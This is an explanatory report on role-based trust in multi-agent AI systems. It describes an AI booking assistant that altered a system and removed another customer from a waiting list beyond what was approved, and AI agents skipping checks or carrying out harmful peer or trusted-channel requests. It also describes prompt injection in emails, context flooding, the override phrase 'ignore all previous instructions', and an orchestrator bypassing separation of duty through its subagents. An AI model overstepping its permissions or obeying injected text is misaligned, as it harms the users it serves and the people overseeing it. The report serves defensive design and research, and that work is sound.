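# Role-Based Trust in Multi-Agent AI Systems and the Compromise of the Orchestrator

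## Orchestrators, subagents and the meanings of trust

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs, called agents, that work together on a task. In many such systems, one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task among other agents, the subagents, and combines their results. The people who build the system must decide how far each agent may rely on the others and what each may do. They often decide this by role before the system runs, and give the orchestrator the most trust. This is static role-based trust, which depends on an agent's role and does not change with its behavior.

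Human offices work in much the same way and have the same weakness. A bad manager can do more damage than a bad clerk because the manager can spoil everyone's work. AI agents have the further problem that text written by a stranger can reach the orchestrator and be mistaken for an order.

### From model to agent

Each agent is built around a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary for developers, describes the bare model as having no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. To do anything in the world, it needs tools, which are functions outside the model such as a web search, a database query or a bank transfer. The model can only write a request for a tool, in an agreed format, and cannot run the tool itself.

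The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It reads the model's request to use a tool, runs the tool, adds the result to the text the model will see next, and calls the model again, until the task is finished or a limit stops the loop. Model and harness together make an agent. Hugging Face acknowledges that usage is unsettled. Some engineers use "harness" for the loop and "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions, while others call everything except the model the harness. This report uses the broad sense because it covers the code that carries messages between agents and enforces permissions. If the harness blocks bank transfers, the model can't send one whatever it writes, whereas a line in its instructions forbidding transfers works only as long as the model follows it.

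A subagent is an agent that another agent calls to do part of a job. It has its own model and instructions, and it may have tools. The caller does not need to know how the subagent works internally. This is convenient, but it also leads to the trust problem, because the orchestrator usually sees only the subagent's report, not the work behind it.

### One request, from user to result

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes how such a system handles a request. A user asks a question, such as which companies make AI agents. The lead agent (the orchestrator) makes a plan and saves it to memory, because the harness cuts off the oldest text when the context grows too long. It then creates subagents and gives each one a written assignment with an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of the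 task. The subagents search the web in parallel and send back findings. The lead agent combines these and decides whether to order more research. When it has enough, a separate agent matches the claims to their sources, and the user gets the answer.

The orchestrator has to give its subagents detailed assignments. In early versions it gave short ones, such as an instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, and one subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. The design therefore depends on an orchestrator that gives precise instructions and subagents that follow them. A subagent's only information about what the user wants is the orchestrator's description. With the models of the time, the system beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test, though multi-agent systems used about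 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as an ordinary chat.

Companies now sell this pattern as a standard product. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, uses it to coordinate long legal drafting, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Multiagent orchestration*, each agent has its own conversation history, and a developer can give each its own instructions and tools. But all the agents share one filesystem, one sandbox (the closed-off environment in which their code runs) and one set of stored credentials. By default, the lead agent can also create new subagents while it works, and these get the lead agent's tools. A subagent cannot delegate to subagents of its own.

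### The invoice office

As an example, an imaginary company receives supplier invoices by email and uses five agents to check and pay them.

| Agent | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The finance manager's instructions and the subagents' reports | Give orders to the four subagents |
| Mail reader | The invoice inbox | Open messages and report what is in them |
| Ledger agent | Purchase orders, supplier records, bank details on file | Look up and update records |
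| Payments agent | Payment orders from the orchestrator | Send bank transfers |
| Reporting agent | The orchestrator's account of the day | Write a daily summary for the finance manager |

A paper supplier sends an invoice for $4,200. The mail reader opens it and reports the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account. The orchestrator asks the ledger agent whether a purchase order matches and whether the account is the one on file. The ledger agent confirms both, so the orchestrator instructs the payments agent to pay. The payments agent sends the money, and the reporting agent adds a line to the summary. The finance manager reads the summary at five o'clock and sees nothing else. The orchestrator has no tool for accessing the bank and doesn't need one, because the payments agent follows its instructions.

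Fraudsters already target offices like this one. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox*, citing findings from Australia's cyber security centre, reports that small businesses make good targets because they often approve payments and account changes based on an email, with no independent check. On 22 October 2026, the email security company Sublime Security observed a campaign of fake invoices for about $88,000 each, mostly sent to financial controllers. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the messages looked to a person like ordinary invoice fraud, with a discount about to expire, but also contained instructions invisible to people and meant for an AI agent reading the mail.

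### Credence, authority and revocability

Suppose the plan for the invoice office contains the sentence "the orchestrator is trusted". It could mean that the other agents believe what the orchestrator tells them, or that they carry out its orders. It leaves open how quickly anybody could put a stop to either. These are separate matters, and Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, divide trust in much this way, into strength, scope and revocability. The terms here are these:

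- **Credence** is how readily one agent accepts another's claims as true.
- **Authority** is what an agent may do, or may instruct others to do.
- **Revocability** is how fast someone can withdraw a permission.

An agent can deserve either credence or authority without deserving both. The mail reader deserves high credence when it reports that an invoice names a certain bank account, since its job is to copy text, but it deserves no authority over money. It deserves less credence on whether the invoice is genuine, because its only evidence comes from the sender. The payments agent must have authority to move money, but nobody has reason to consult it about a supplier. The reporting agent cannot spend money, but the finance manager believes its summary, so leaving out one transfer can do real harm.

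Confusing authority with credibility does the most harm in the orchestrator's case. The orchestrator needs authority to order payments, or the office does not function. That authority alone is no reason for the payments agent to accept the orchestrator's claim that the ledger agent has confirmed the account. The payments agent could check this with the ledger agent directly. A system that accepts such claims merely because the orchestrator has authority skips a check that would take only one message.

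Revocability is easy to forget because it matters only when something goes wrong. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns of systems that check permissions once, at start-up, and keep relying on the result after it is out of date. In one of its scenarios, a customer-support agent keeps using stored authorisations after an attacker has taken over a scheduling component, and the attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. In the invoice office, the same fault could mean that the finance manager suspects a problem at ten in the morning and cancels the orchestrator's permission to order payments, but money goes out for another fourteen hours because the harness reads the permissions file only at midnight.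 Even immediate revocation would not recover money already sent.

### How an agent becomes compromised

An agent is compromised when it serves an attacker's goal or some other harmful one. Prompt injection is the best known of several ways this can happen. Someone places text in material that the agent will read, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. A user can do this directly. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the system but writes something that it will later read. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

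David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how the models work. Older attacks on databases also disguised commands as data, and engineers stopped them by making the database handle the two separately. An LLM has no such separation. It receives one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to prefer its proper instructions or by marking which passages are data, but David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever fix the weakness completely. Attackers are already trying to exploit it. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails built to manipulate both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

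Other attacks don't go through the inbox. An attacker can plant a false entry in an agent's long-term memory, such as a note that the paper supplier has changed banks, that misleads the agent weeks later, or tamper with the model or a component before the company installs it. An outsider with stolen keys can send messages in an agent's name without influencing any model. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that prompt injection, misuse of tools and poisoned memory often have the same structural cause, the loss of a boundary that should keep information from controlling what the agent does. One of the survey's five boundaries is between agents, and it fails when one agent treats another's message as trusted reasoning by default.

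An AI agent can cause harm without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. It achieved what the user wanted by means the user had not approved, and it could not undo the removal. The six agencies' guidance gives a similar hypothetical case, in which an agent told to maximise a server's uptime switches off security updates because they cause restarts. The agencies add that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, including hiding their abilities and intentions.

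From outside, these causes can be hard to tell apart. Suppose the invoice office pays six invoices that have no matching purchase orders. A hidden line in an email may have led the orchestrator to treat the checks as complete. Or the orchestrator may have been instructed to clear the queue by the weekend and skipped the ledger check because it was slow. In both cases the bank statement is the same, and the core of the log shows the orchestrator ordering the payments and the payments agent making them. The cause still matters for the repair, because a better mail filter helps only in the first case. Requiring the payments agent to get confirmation directly from the ledger agent before paying helps in both, which is a good reason to study the two kinds of failure together.

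### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The principle of least privilege, a computer security rule from long before LLMs, limits such damage by giving each component only the permissions its job requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar assistant that breaks this rule because it can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. In the invoice office, the rule would let the mail reader open messages but not send or delete them.

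The rule has a gap when applied to one agent at a time. The orchestrator has no banking tool, so an auditor who looked only at its tools would approve it, even though it can trigger any payment the company can make. The list should also include what the orchestrator may tell other agents to do.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of this gap. It describes an incident at Norm Hardy's former employer, Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. The system's compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could specify a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user specified the billing file. The operating system found that the compiler was allowed to write there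 and let it overwrite the billing records.

No part of the system had malfunctioned. Hardy argued that the compiler was acting on authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. Checking file names would not have helped, because some users were allowed to write in that directory and the list of sensitive files kept changing. He proposed using a capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file cannot make it the output file.

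A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The six agencies describe a modern example in which a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and other agents have come to rely on it. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. In the logs, these actions look like a trusted agent's normal activity.

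Hardy's compiler could keep its two authorities apart once it had the means, but an LLM reads its employer's instructions and a stranger's email as one text, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises designers to limit what the system can do rather than count on keeping bad text out. He also cites a simple rule, from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken literally, the rule would stop the invoice office's orchestrator from ordering payments whenever it handled a report on a supplier's email, and handling those reports is most of its work.

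The orchestrator is thus in the same position as the compiler. It has the finance manager's authority, and it reads text that anyone can send by email. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that when one agent trusts another completely, an attacker who takes over the trusted agent can harm the one that relies on it, and further agents too. In the invoice office, the orchestrator is the trusted agent, and all four subagents rely on it. This raises the question of what happens when designers fix trust by role and the agent in the most trusted role fails.

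## How trust is assigned by role

Several parties usually set trust in a multi-agent system, each in a different way. The system's engineers choose which tools each agent gets. The firm that trained the model has taught it whose instructions to put first, and cloud administrators decide which agents can contact each other. An agent's publisher may advertise its skills, and some designers add a numerical score. All of these turn a role into a level of trust, but software outside the model enforces only some of them.

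### Tools and credentials

The most direct method is to list the tools each role may use. This method comes from role-based access control, which companies have used for human staff since the 1990s. An administrator gives permissions to roles and then assigns people to those roles, instead of setting permissions for each person. For example, if a hospital lets nurses read patient charts, a new nurse can read them from the first shift.

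The model consists of users, roles and permissions, with two relations between them. Let UA contain the pair (u, r) when user u holds role r, and let PA contain the pair (r, p) when role r carries permission p. User u then has permission p exactly when (u, r) is in UA and (r, p) is in PA for some role r. Fuller versions add role hierarchies, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it, and separation of duty, which bars one person from holding two roles that are dangerous together. For example, an accounts department does not let the person who edits suppliers' bank details also release payments.

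In a multi-agent system, agents take the place of the users. The developer writes each agent's tool list and supplies the credentials, such as the key to the bank's payment service. The harness checks each request against the agent's list, which stays the same until the developer edits it.

How well a permission check works depends on where it sits in the system. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SemaClaw* that existing open-source systems commonly treat permissions as application settings or as wrappers around single tools, which they consider insufficient for agents that work out their steps as they go. Their open-source framework for personal agents builds the check into the runtime, the layer that executes every action, and high-risk actions must wait there for explicit authorization.

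Some roles are defined only by text, as when a developer writes in the ledger agent's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context, that it must never change bank details without a second confirmation. In *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, a survey of agent architectures, Wibowo and Polyzos (2026) judge prompt-level security insufficient without outside checks. They also describe context flooding, an attack in which the attacker keeps up a harmless conversation until it exceeds the model's context and the oldest text, including the safety rules, drops out. The attacker then sends the malicious request. Developers can pin the rules so that the harness never cuts them. Context flooding can't remove a tool list in the harness, because the list was never part of the conversation.

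### Whose instructions count

A tool list determines only what an agent can do. Developers rely on a ranking of message sources, which the model learns in training, to determine whom the agent should obey. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their rankings.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command. Root rules, which come only from the document itself and which nobody can override, rank highest. System messages from OpenAI come next, followed by developer instructions, user instructions, and guidelines that context alone can override. Tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher level, or the later one if both are at the same level.

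OpenAI replaced this edition on 29 October 2026. The new one, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the guidance around five values but keeps the order of command. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) gives the company's summary, in which OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

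Every message carries a role, such as "developer" or "user", and an orchestrator's place in this hierarchy depends on the role given to its messages. The application sets that role, not the model, and the programmer who wrote that part of the harness may not have thought of it as a decision about trust. Suppose a developer message tells the payments agent to pay only into accounts on file, and the orchestrator then tells it to pay into a new account. If the harness delivers the orchestrator's instruction as a user message, the developer's rule outranks it and the payments agent should refuse. If the harness delivers it as a developer message, the two have equal rank, and the later instruction replaces the earlier one. If the harness delivers it as tool output, it has no authority, and the agent should not act on it unless a higher-ranked instruction tells it to.

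The same issue arises when agents report back to the orchestrator. If the mail reader's report arrives as tool output, any instruction in it has no authority by default. But OpenAI describes the user role as covering both what end users type and, as a catch-all, other data the developer wants to supply. If a harness pastes the report into a user message without marking it as quoted, it gives a stranger's sentence the same authority as one from the finance manager.

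Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) defines "principals" as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to, namely Anthropic, operators (the businesses and individuals who build on the model) and users. A party's role in the conversation decides which of these it is, regardless of what kind of entity it is, so an AI can be a principal too. The document explicitly says that when Claude orchestrates subagents that are also Claude, the orchestrator acts as operator, user or both for each of them. It classes what the subagents send back as "conversational inputs", along with search results and documents, and Claude should treat any instructions in such material as information rather than orders.

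Anthropic separates how much Claude should believe a source from whether Claude should follow its instructions. Claude may reasonably rely on the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and it should be sceptical of content from a poor website, but it doesn't have to follow instructions from either. An orchestrator must likewise judge how much to believe a subagent's report.

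The constitution also limits operators' authority. Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted manager. It should follow an unexplained instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, and give less benefit of the doubt as the possible harm grows. An order to pay a supplier at a new account is clearly plausible, since suppliers do change banks. Whether the payments agent complies then depends on how much harm it thinks the order could do, which it has to judge from little more than the order itself.

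Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude should give text in a user's message that claims to come from the operator no more than a user's trust unless something verifies it. Claude can be less wary if the text asks for more caution, because it would honour that request from a user anyway. By this reasoning, a payments agent that treats the orchestrator as its user should not gain confidence from an unverified line saying the developer has waived the account check, but it could act on one asking it to check twice.

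Only training enforces either ranking. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the spec. *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, similarly warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals. The companies can change the rankings by publishing a new edition and training on it. Developers can choose the labels and delegate authority within the order, but they can't rewrite it. Anthropic acknowledges that roles in automated settings can be ambiguous or clear only from context, and it expects to provide more guidance for these settings.

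### Zones and agent cards

Deployment guidance applies to the network that connects the agents and doesn't change the model. *Secure multi-agent orchestration*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), advises customers to sort agents into trust zones by role, capability and risk, and to allow messages between zones only along documented paths. The customer's administrators define the zones, and both the network and the application enforce them.

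AWS grades customers on five levels. At the lowest, all the agents share one network, with encryption in transit but no check on who sent a message. The second level puts agents of different trust tiers in separate network segments. At the third, agents sign messages that cross a boundary, using separate keys for each zone, so the receiver can detect a message altered in a queue. The fourth adds monitoring for unusual traffic between agents and written policies that are checked at each tool call to determine whether the agent may use the tool. At the fifth, automatic checks continually compare the zone settings with what the administrators intended and raise an alert if someone opens an unauthorized connection. Administrators change zones by changing the configuration, which in a well-run company means editing a file and having the edit reviewed.

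AWS lists putting the whole system in one zone as a common mistake, because a problem with any agent can then spread before anyone understands its extent. Another is granting permissions that let any user or program start, stop or modify any workflow in the company's account. Careful restrictions on the agents then offer little protection, since a minor program elsewhere in the company can rewrite the process that directs them.

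In the invoice office, a sensible administrator would put the mail reader in an outer zone and the ledger and payments agents in an inner one. The mail reader could then reach the payments agent only through the orchestrator, which must connect to both for the office to pay anyone. Text from a stranger's email can therefore reach the payments agent in two permitted steps. Signatures do not prevent this, because they prove only that the orchestrator sent the order and that nobody changed it on the way. An order that the orchestrator took from an email would carry the same valid signature.

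Zones suit a company that runs all its own agents. Wibowo and Polyzos distinguish such closed systems, which have a single control plane, from open ones, in which agents by different developers find and delegate work to each other. Agents in an open system need a way to describe themselves. In the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), they use an agent card, a structured text file that, according to AWS, gives the agent's name, capabilities, supported skills and authentication requirements.

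The agent's publisher writes the card and can change it at any time. The card enforces nothing by itself. Its authentication requirements specify what proof of identity callers must provide, which protects the published agent but does little for the caller. Suppose the invoice office starts using an outside agent whose card lists currency conversion as a skill. The orchestrator gives the agent a role, and some trust along with it, based on what its publisher wrote. AWS wants a verified identity behind every card lookup, delegated task and returned result, which would help against spoofed identities. But a genuine publisher can still exaggerate the agent's abilities or replace the model behind the card without updating the card.

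### Starting scores

A designer can also express trust as a number. The orchestrator might begin at 0.9, the ledger agent at 0.8 and the mail reader at 0.5, and the payments agent might accept orders only from senders at 0.7 or above. The designer chooses the scores and the threshold, and the harness can enforce them by comparing the sender's score with the threshold before it delivers an order. The scores change only when the designer edits them, unless the system updates them based on the agents' behaviour.

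These trust scores look more exact than they are. With a fixed threshold of 0.7, senders at 0.71 and 0.99 get identical treatment, so a list of approved senders would work just as well. It is also unclear what a score of 0.9 measures. If it were the probability that an order from the orchestrator is sound, an office that makes forty payments a day should expect four of them to be bad, which no finance manager would accept. The score is better read as a rank. A single score per agent also cannot represent credence and authority separately.

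### The role table for the invoice office

Writing out the permissions shows most clearly what fixed roles grant. "Own" means the harness gives the agent the permission directly. "Via" means the agent can get the action done by instructing another agent.

| Permission | Orchestrator | Mail reader | Ledger agent | Payments agent | Reporting agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give orders to subagents | Own | – | – | – | – |
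| Open messages in the invoice inbox | Via mail reader | Own | – | – | – |
| Look up orders, suppliers and bank details | Via ledger agent | – | Own | – | – |
| Change those records | Via ledger agent | – | Own | – | – |
| Send bank transfers | Via payments agent | – | – | Own | – |
| Write the daily summary | Via reporting agent | – | – | – | Own |

The orchestrator has all six permissions when both the "own" and "via" entries are counted. An ordinary access review counts only the "own" entries, of which the orchestrator has one and the ledger agent has two, so the ledger agent looks more powerful.

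The general rule is short. Let T(a) be the permissions that agent a holds directly, and D(a) the set of agents that carry out its orders. Its effective permissions E(a) are then

E(a) = T(a) ∪ E(b₁) ∪ E(b₂) ∪ …, for every agent b in D(a).

The four subagents don't give orders to any other agent, so E equals T for each of them. The orchestrator's E is its own single permission plus all of its subagents' permissions. Removing the orchestrator's own tools therefore barely reduces its E, while adding a subagent that obeys it increases E. The formula gives an upper limit on effective permissions, which the orchestrator reaches only if its subagents do whatever it asks within their tools. If a payments agent refuses some orders, the orchestrator's actual effective permissions are below that limit.

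In traditional access-control terms, the orchestrator is a senior role that inherits the privileges of every role beneath it, though nobody declared the hierarchy. *Multi-Agent Trust Boundary Violations*, part of a risk catalogue from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, treats privilege inheritance between agents as a design flaw. It also lists hub-and-spoke attacks, in which an attacker compromises a central coordinator to influence many agents at once. In an orchestrated system, the inheritance is deliberate because the orchestrator's job is to complete tasks using other agents' tools.

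Separation of duty is weakened most. The office formally observes it, because the ledger agent edits bank details and the payments agent sends money. But using only steps the table permits, the orchestrator can have the ledger agent record a new account for the paper supplier, get its truthful confirmation that the account is on file, and order the payment.

Mowshowitz notes a new provision in OpenAI's current spec that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. An orchestrator that followed this rule would not use the payments agent to do something its developer had forbidden it to do. The rule is sound, but the orchestrator itself has to apply it, and a compromised orchestrator may not.

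### The case for fixed roles

Role tables can still be reasonable. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer to cultivate a model's judgement, but they acknowledge that clear rules have benefits. People can know in advance what the rules permit, violations are easier to spot, nobody has to rely on the good sense of whoever follows the rules, and it is harder to manipulate the model into behaving badly. They think rules make most sense where errors are serious enough that predictability becomes critical, or where individual judgement may not be robust. Sending money based on emails fits that description well.

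An auditor can read the invoice office's table in a minute and compare it with the log. If the mail reader ever sent a transfer, something went wrong, and the auditor can see that without interpreting the model's reasoning. The check takes almost no compute, because looking up a row does not require another call to a model. It also works on the first day, when no agent has a record to judge. A fixed table has an advantage over a system that rewards good conduct, because an agent cannot gain access to the bank by behaving well for a month.

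The audit assumes that agents do the work their titles suggest. Zhu and colleagues report that developers often run into "pseudo-orchestration", in which the nominal orchestrator does most of the reasoning itself and never produces a division of labour that anyone could check. An invoice office with this problem would still have five roles on paper, but the ledger check might be only a sentence in the orchestrator's own reasoning, and the table would not show this.

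### What a role table cannot express

A role table doesn't record whether an agent is currently compromised. Suppose the orchestrator has read only the finance manager's instructions. Ten minutes later, it reads a report on an email with a hidden command and starts acting for whoever wrote the command. Its permissions stay the same until a person notices and edits the table.

The table also doesn't record where an instruction originated. A transfer uses the same permission whether the finance manager or a fraudster asked for it. The message rankings record only the most recent source. Under Anthropic's rules, the orchestrator should treat the text of an email as information, not as instructions. If it acts on the email anyway and writes a payment order, the payments agent, which never sees the email, receives the order as one from its operator or user. The fraudster's request has gained authority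 even though the harness labelled every message correctly.

Finally, a role includes every permission the job might require, while a single task needs only some of them. The office usually pays invoices into accounts already on file, but a few times a year a supplier changes banks, so the ledger agent's role includes permission to edit bank details. With a fixed table of permissions, the designer must either remove this permission, which blocks legitimate changes, or keep it, which leaves every supplier's bank details open to editing all year. One way to address this is to use attenuated permissions, which are narrowed to fit the task.

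## How agents respond to messages from agents they trust

The harness can block some of the orchestrator's orders to its subagents. Each subagent's model decides whether to follow the rest, and researchers have tested how much that decision depends on who appears to have sent the order.

### The Trust Paradox study

Xu and colleagues tested pairs of agents in which a seeker asks a custodian for help with a task. The custodian holds confidential information and should help, but release only what the task needs. They set the custodian's trust in the seeker at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and ran 1,488 exchanges over 19 invented scenarios, set in a company, on a deep-sea expedition and in a colony on Mars.

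The researchers illustrate their predictions with a payroll example. A project manager's agent needs the team's staff costs for next quarter's budget. The custodian has every employee's name, salary and home address, but the budget needs only a total. At a trust level of 0.1, they expected the custodian to give only the total, such as $50,000 a month. At 0.5, it would add averages by grade, such as $8,000 for senior engineers and $6,000 for mid-level ones. The averages name nobody, but if the team has only one senior engineer, they reveal that person's salary. At 0.9, the custodian would hand over the full list of names and salaries. The dollar figures are only illustrative.

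The study uses two measures. The Over-Exposure Rate is the share of exchanges in which the custodian's final answer contains anything beyond the minimum. If four payroll answers out of ten go beyond the total, the rate is 0.4, whether they add averages or the whole list. Authorization Drift is the variance of that rate across the three trust levels. With equal weights, if r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rates and r̄ is their mean, then

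AD = [(r₁ − r̄)² + (r₂ − r̄)² + (r₃ − r̄)²] / 3.

Drift ranges from 0, when trust makes no difference, to 0.222. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, had rates of 0.05, 0.22 and 0.71, which give a mean of 0.327 and a drift of 0.078. The formula ignores direction, so a custodian that leaked less to agents it trusted could get the same score.

| Model and framework | Over-exposure at trust 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 | Drift |
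|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, AgentScope | 5% | 34% | 41% | 0.0243 |
| DeepSeek, AgentScope | 12% | 42% | 50% | 0.0268 |
| Qwen, AgentScope | 13% | 37% | 56% | 0.0310 |
| Llama-3-8B, AgentScope | 5% | 22% | 71% | 0.0783 |
| DeepSeek, AutoGen | 38% | 55% | 56% | 0.0068 |
| DeepSeek, LangGraph | 26% | 46% | 47% | 0.0093 (recalculated) |

Over-exposure rose with trust in every row. The framework, the software library that runs the agents, also made a large difference. At the lowest trust level, DeepSeek leaked three times as often under AutoGen as under AgentScope. AutoGen leaked often at every trust level, so its low drift does not show that it is safe. Xu and colleagues report a drift of 0.0296 for LangGraph and call it the most sensitive framework, but the drift calculated from its average rates is only 0.0093, close to AutoGen's. The other five reported drift figures match those calculated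 from the averages.

Urgent or unexpected requests led to over-exposure in 41% of cases, while impersonation led to it in 20%, perhaps because the models recognised the trick more easily. In one urgent scenario, a gold warehouse is on fire and an employee asks the manager for the password to help move the gold. Under AgentScope, GPT and DeepSeek never gave the password at trust 0.1 and always gave it at 0.5 and 0.9. A sensible human manager might also give the password to a trusted employee. The study's strict baseline counts any release of sensitive information as a violation, so some of the violations it counts may be good decisions.

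### What the trust number changes

The custodian's prompt says either "You trust Jay very much" or that it does not trust Jay at all, sometimes with a line about past work together. The custodian never observes the seeker's conduct over time. A higher trust number also loosens the filter on the custodian's answers and allows them to include more detail, so some of the extra leakage is built into the experiment. The study measures how the custodian responds to a stated level of trust combined with looser controls, and cannot show whether trust earned through experience would have the same effect.

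Even a trust score based on an agent's actual conduct may reach the model as a label that it has to accept without verification. For example, a defence in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) adjusts each agent's weight according to how often it has been correct, writes the weights into the system prompt, and tells the model to treat them as its primary guide.

Xu and colleagues report that trust both improves the agents' work and increases leakage, which they call a paradox. The evidence for the improvement is weaker, because the success rates they quote for Llama-3-8B, about 0.05, 0.22 and 0.71, are identical to its over-exposure rates. If these are leakage figures, they don't measure whether the work improved.

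The researchers tested two defences on DeepSeek and Llama-3-8B. The first splits a secret among several custodians so that none can reveal all of it alone. At trust 0.9, it cut over-exposure from 50% to 39% for DeepSeek and from 71% to 38% for Llama. At trust 0.1, the rates rose to 21% and 15%, because the custodians exchanged more messages and the strict measure counted some of the additional metadata as exposure. The second defence adds a guardian agent that coaches the custodian and checks its answers before they go out. It cut the high-trust rates to 40% and 36%. The researchers recommend using both defences together, but they did not test the combination. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) proposes a different response to the paradox, in which an agent's permissions depend on the weakest verified part of its trustworthiness.

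### When a peer agent asks for something harmful

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could get agents with access to a computer's command line to install malware that gives an attacker remote control of the machine. The command came from the user, from hidden text in a document the agent retrieved, or from another agent that had read such a document.

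The paper exists in versions with different results, which has caused confusion in later accounts.

| Version | Models tested | Vulnerable to user's request | Vulnerable to document | Vulnerable to peer agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 17 | 41.2% | 52.9% | 82.4% |
| Later | 18 | 94.4% | 83.3% | 100% |

The later version drops one small Llama model and adds GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also tests each model with six malicious prompts and counts it as vulnerable if any of them works. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B resisted the peer agent in the earlier version and are also in the later one, so repeated attempts probably explain the rise to 100% better than the change of models does.

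The 100% figure makes the difference between channels look larger than it is. The malware ran in about 81% of attempts when a peer agent asked, 74% when the user asked and 58% when the command came from a document. Six of the 18 models obeyed the peer more often than the user, seven obeyed both equally often, and five obeyed the peer less often. For a few models the difference was large. Llama 4 never ran the malware when the command came from the user or a document, but ran it in four of six attempts when a peer asked. Claude 4 Opus ran it twice for the user, once when the command came from a document and five times for a peer.

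The experiment also changed more than the sender. The user's message and the hidden text surrounded the command with suspicious language, such as a demand in garbled spelling to run it at once without asking for confirmation, while the peer agent passed on only the command. The receiving agent was also told in its system prompt that other agents would call it to complete operations, which gave the peer something like a user's position. A model might therefore have refused the user because of the wording and obeyed the peer because its assigned job was to complete operations for other agents. Lupinacci and colleagues attribute the difference to trust between agents, but their design cannot separate that explanation from these others.

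An orchestrator writes its own instructions, so an attack that passes through it can lose the odd phrasing that might have alerted the next agent. For example, a fraudulent email to an invoice office might contain a clumsy order to ignore all previous instructions, while the payments agent receives a plainly worded request to pay $4,200 to a supplier.

The researchers then gave three models a more limited tool that could only ping another computer to check whether it responds. None of them ran the malware for a peer, because each used only the address from the message. The attack worked on all three when the tool was based on `find`, a file-search program that can also run commands. The peer's request was harmful both times, but whether these models resisted depended on what the tool allowed.

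### Changing only the sender's label

*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) ran a cleaner test, putting newer models in charge of simulated life support and sending them the same attack text under different labels. Grok 4.7 carried out the attack in all six episodes where the text came through a trusted channel and in none of the six where it came from a peer. Grok 4.6 cut life support in every trusted episode and in none of the 15 labelled untrusted. GPT-5.6 Luna also carried out the attack more often under trusted labels. The samples are small, but a six-to-zero split on identical text is unlikely to be chance.

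Being called a "peer" gave an attacker much less power here than it seemed to in the malware experiment. This may be because the agents in that experiment were instructed to work for whoever called them. A subagent's relationship with its orchestrator is more like that arrangement, and like the trusted channel, than like a conversation between equals. The scenario also mattered. When the text came from a peer, Grok 4.6 left life support switched off in all five episodes of a minimal scenario but in none of the six episodes of another.

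Other 2026 experiments also found that rank affects compliance. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), agents complied more often with unsafe requests from requesters of higher status, though some of the requests were mild, such as one for a dirty joke. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested a workplace scenario in which a manager claims to authorise an exemption from a rule. The claim sharply reduced compliance with the rule in every model tested, as did a cost-cutting instruction from the board.

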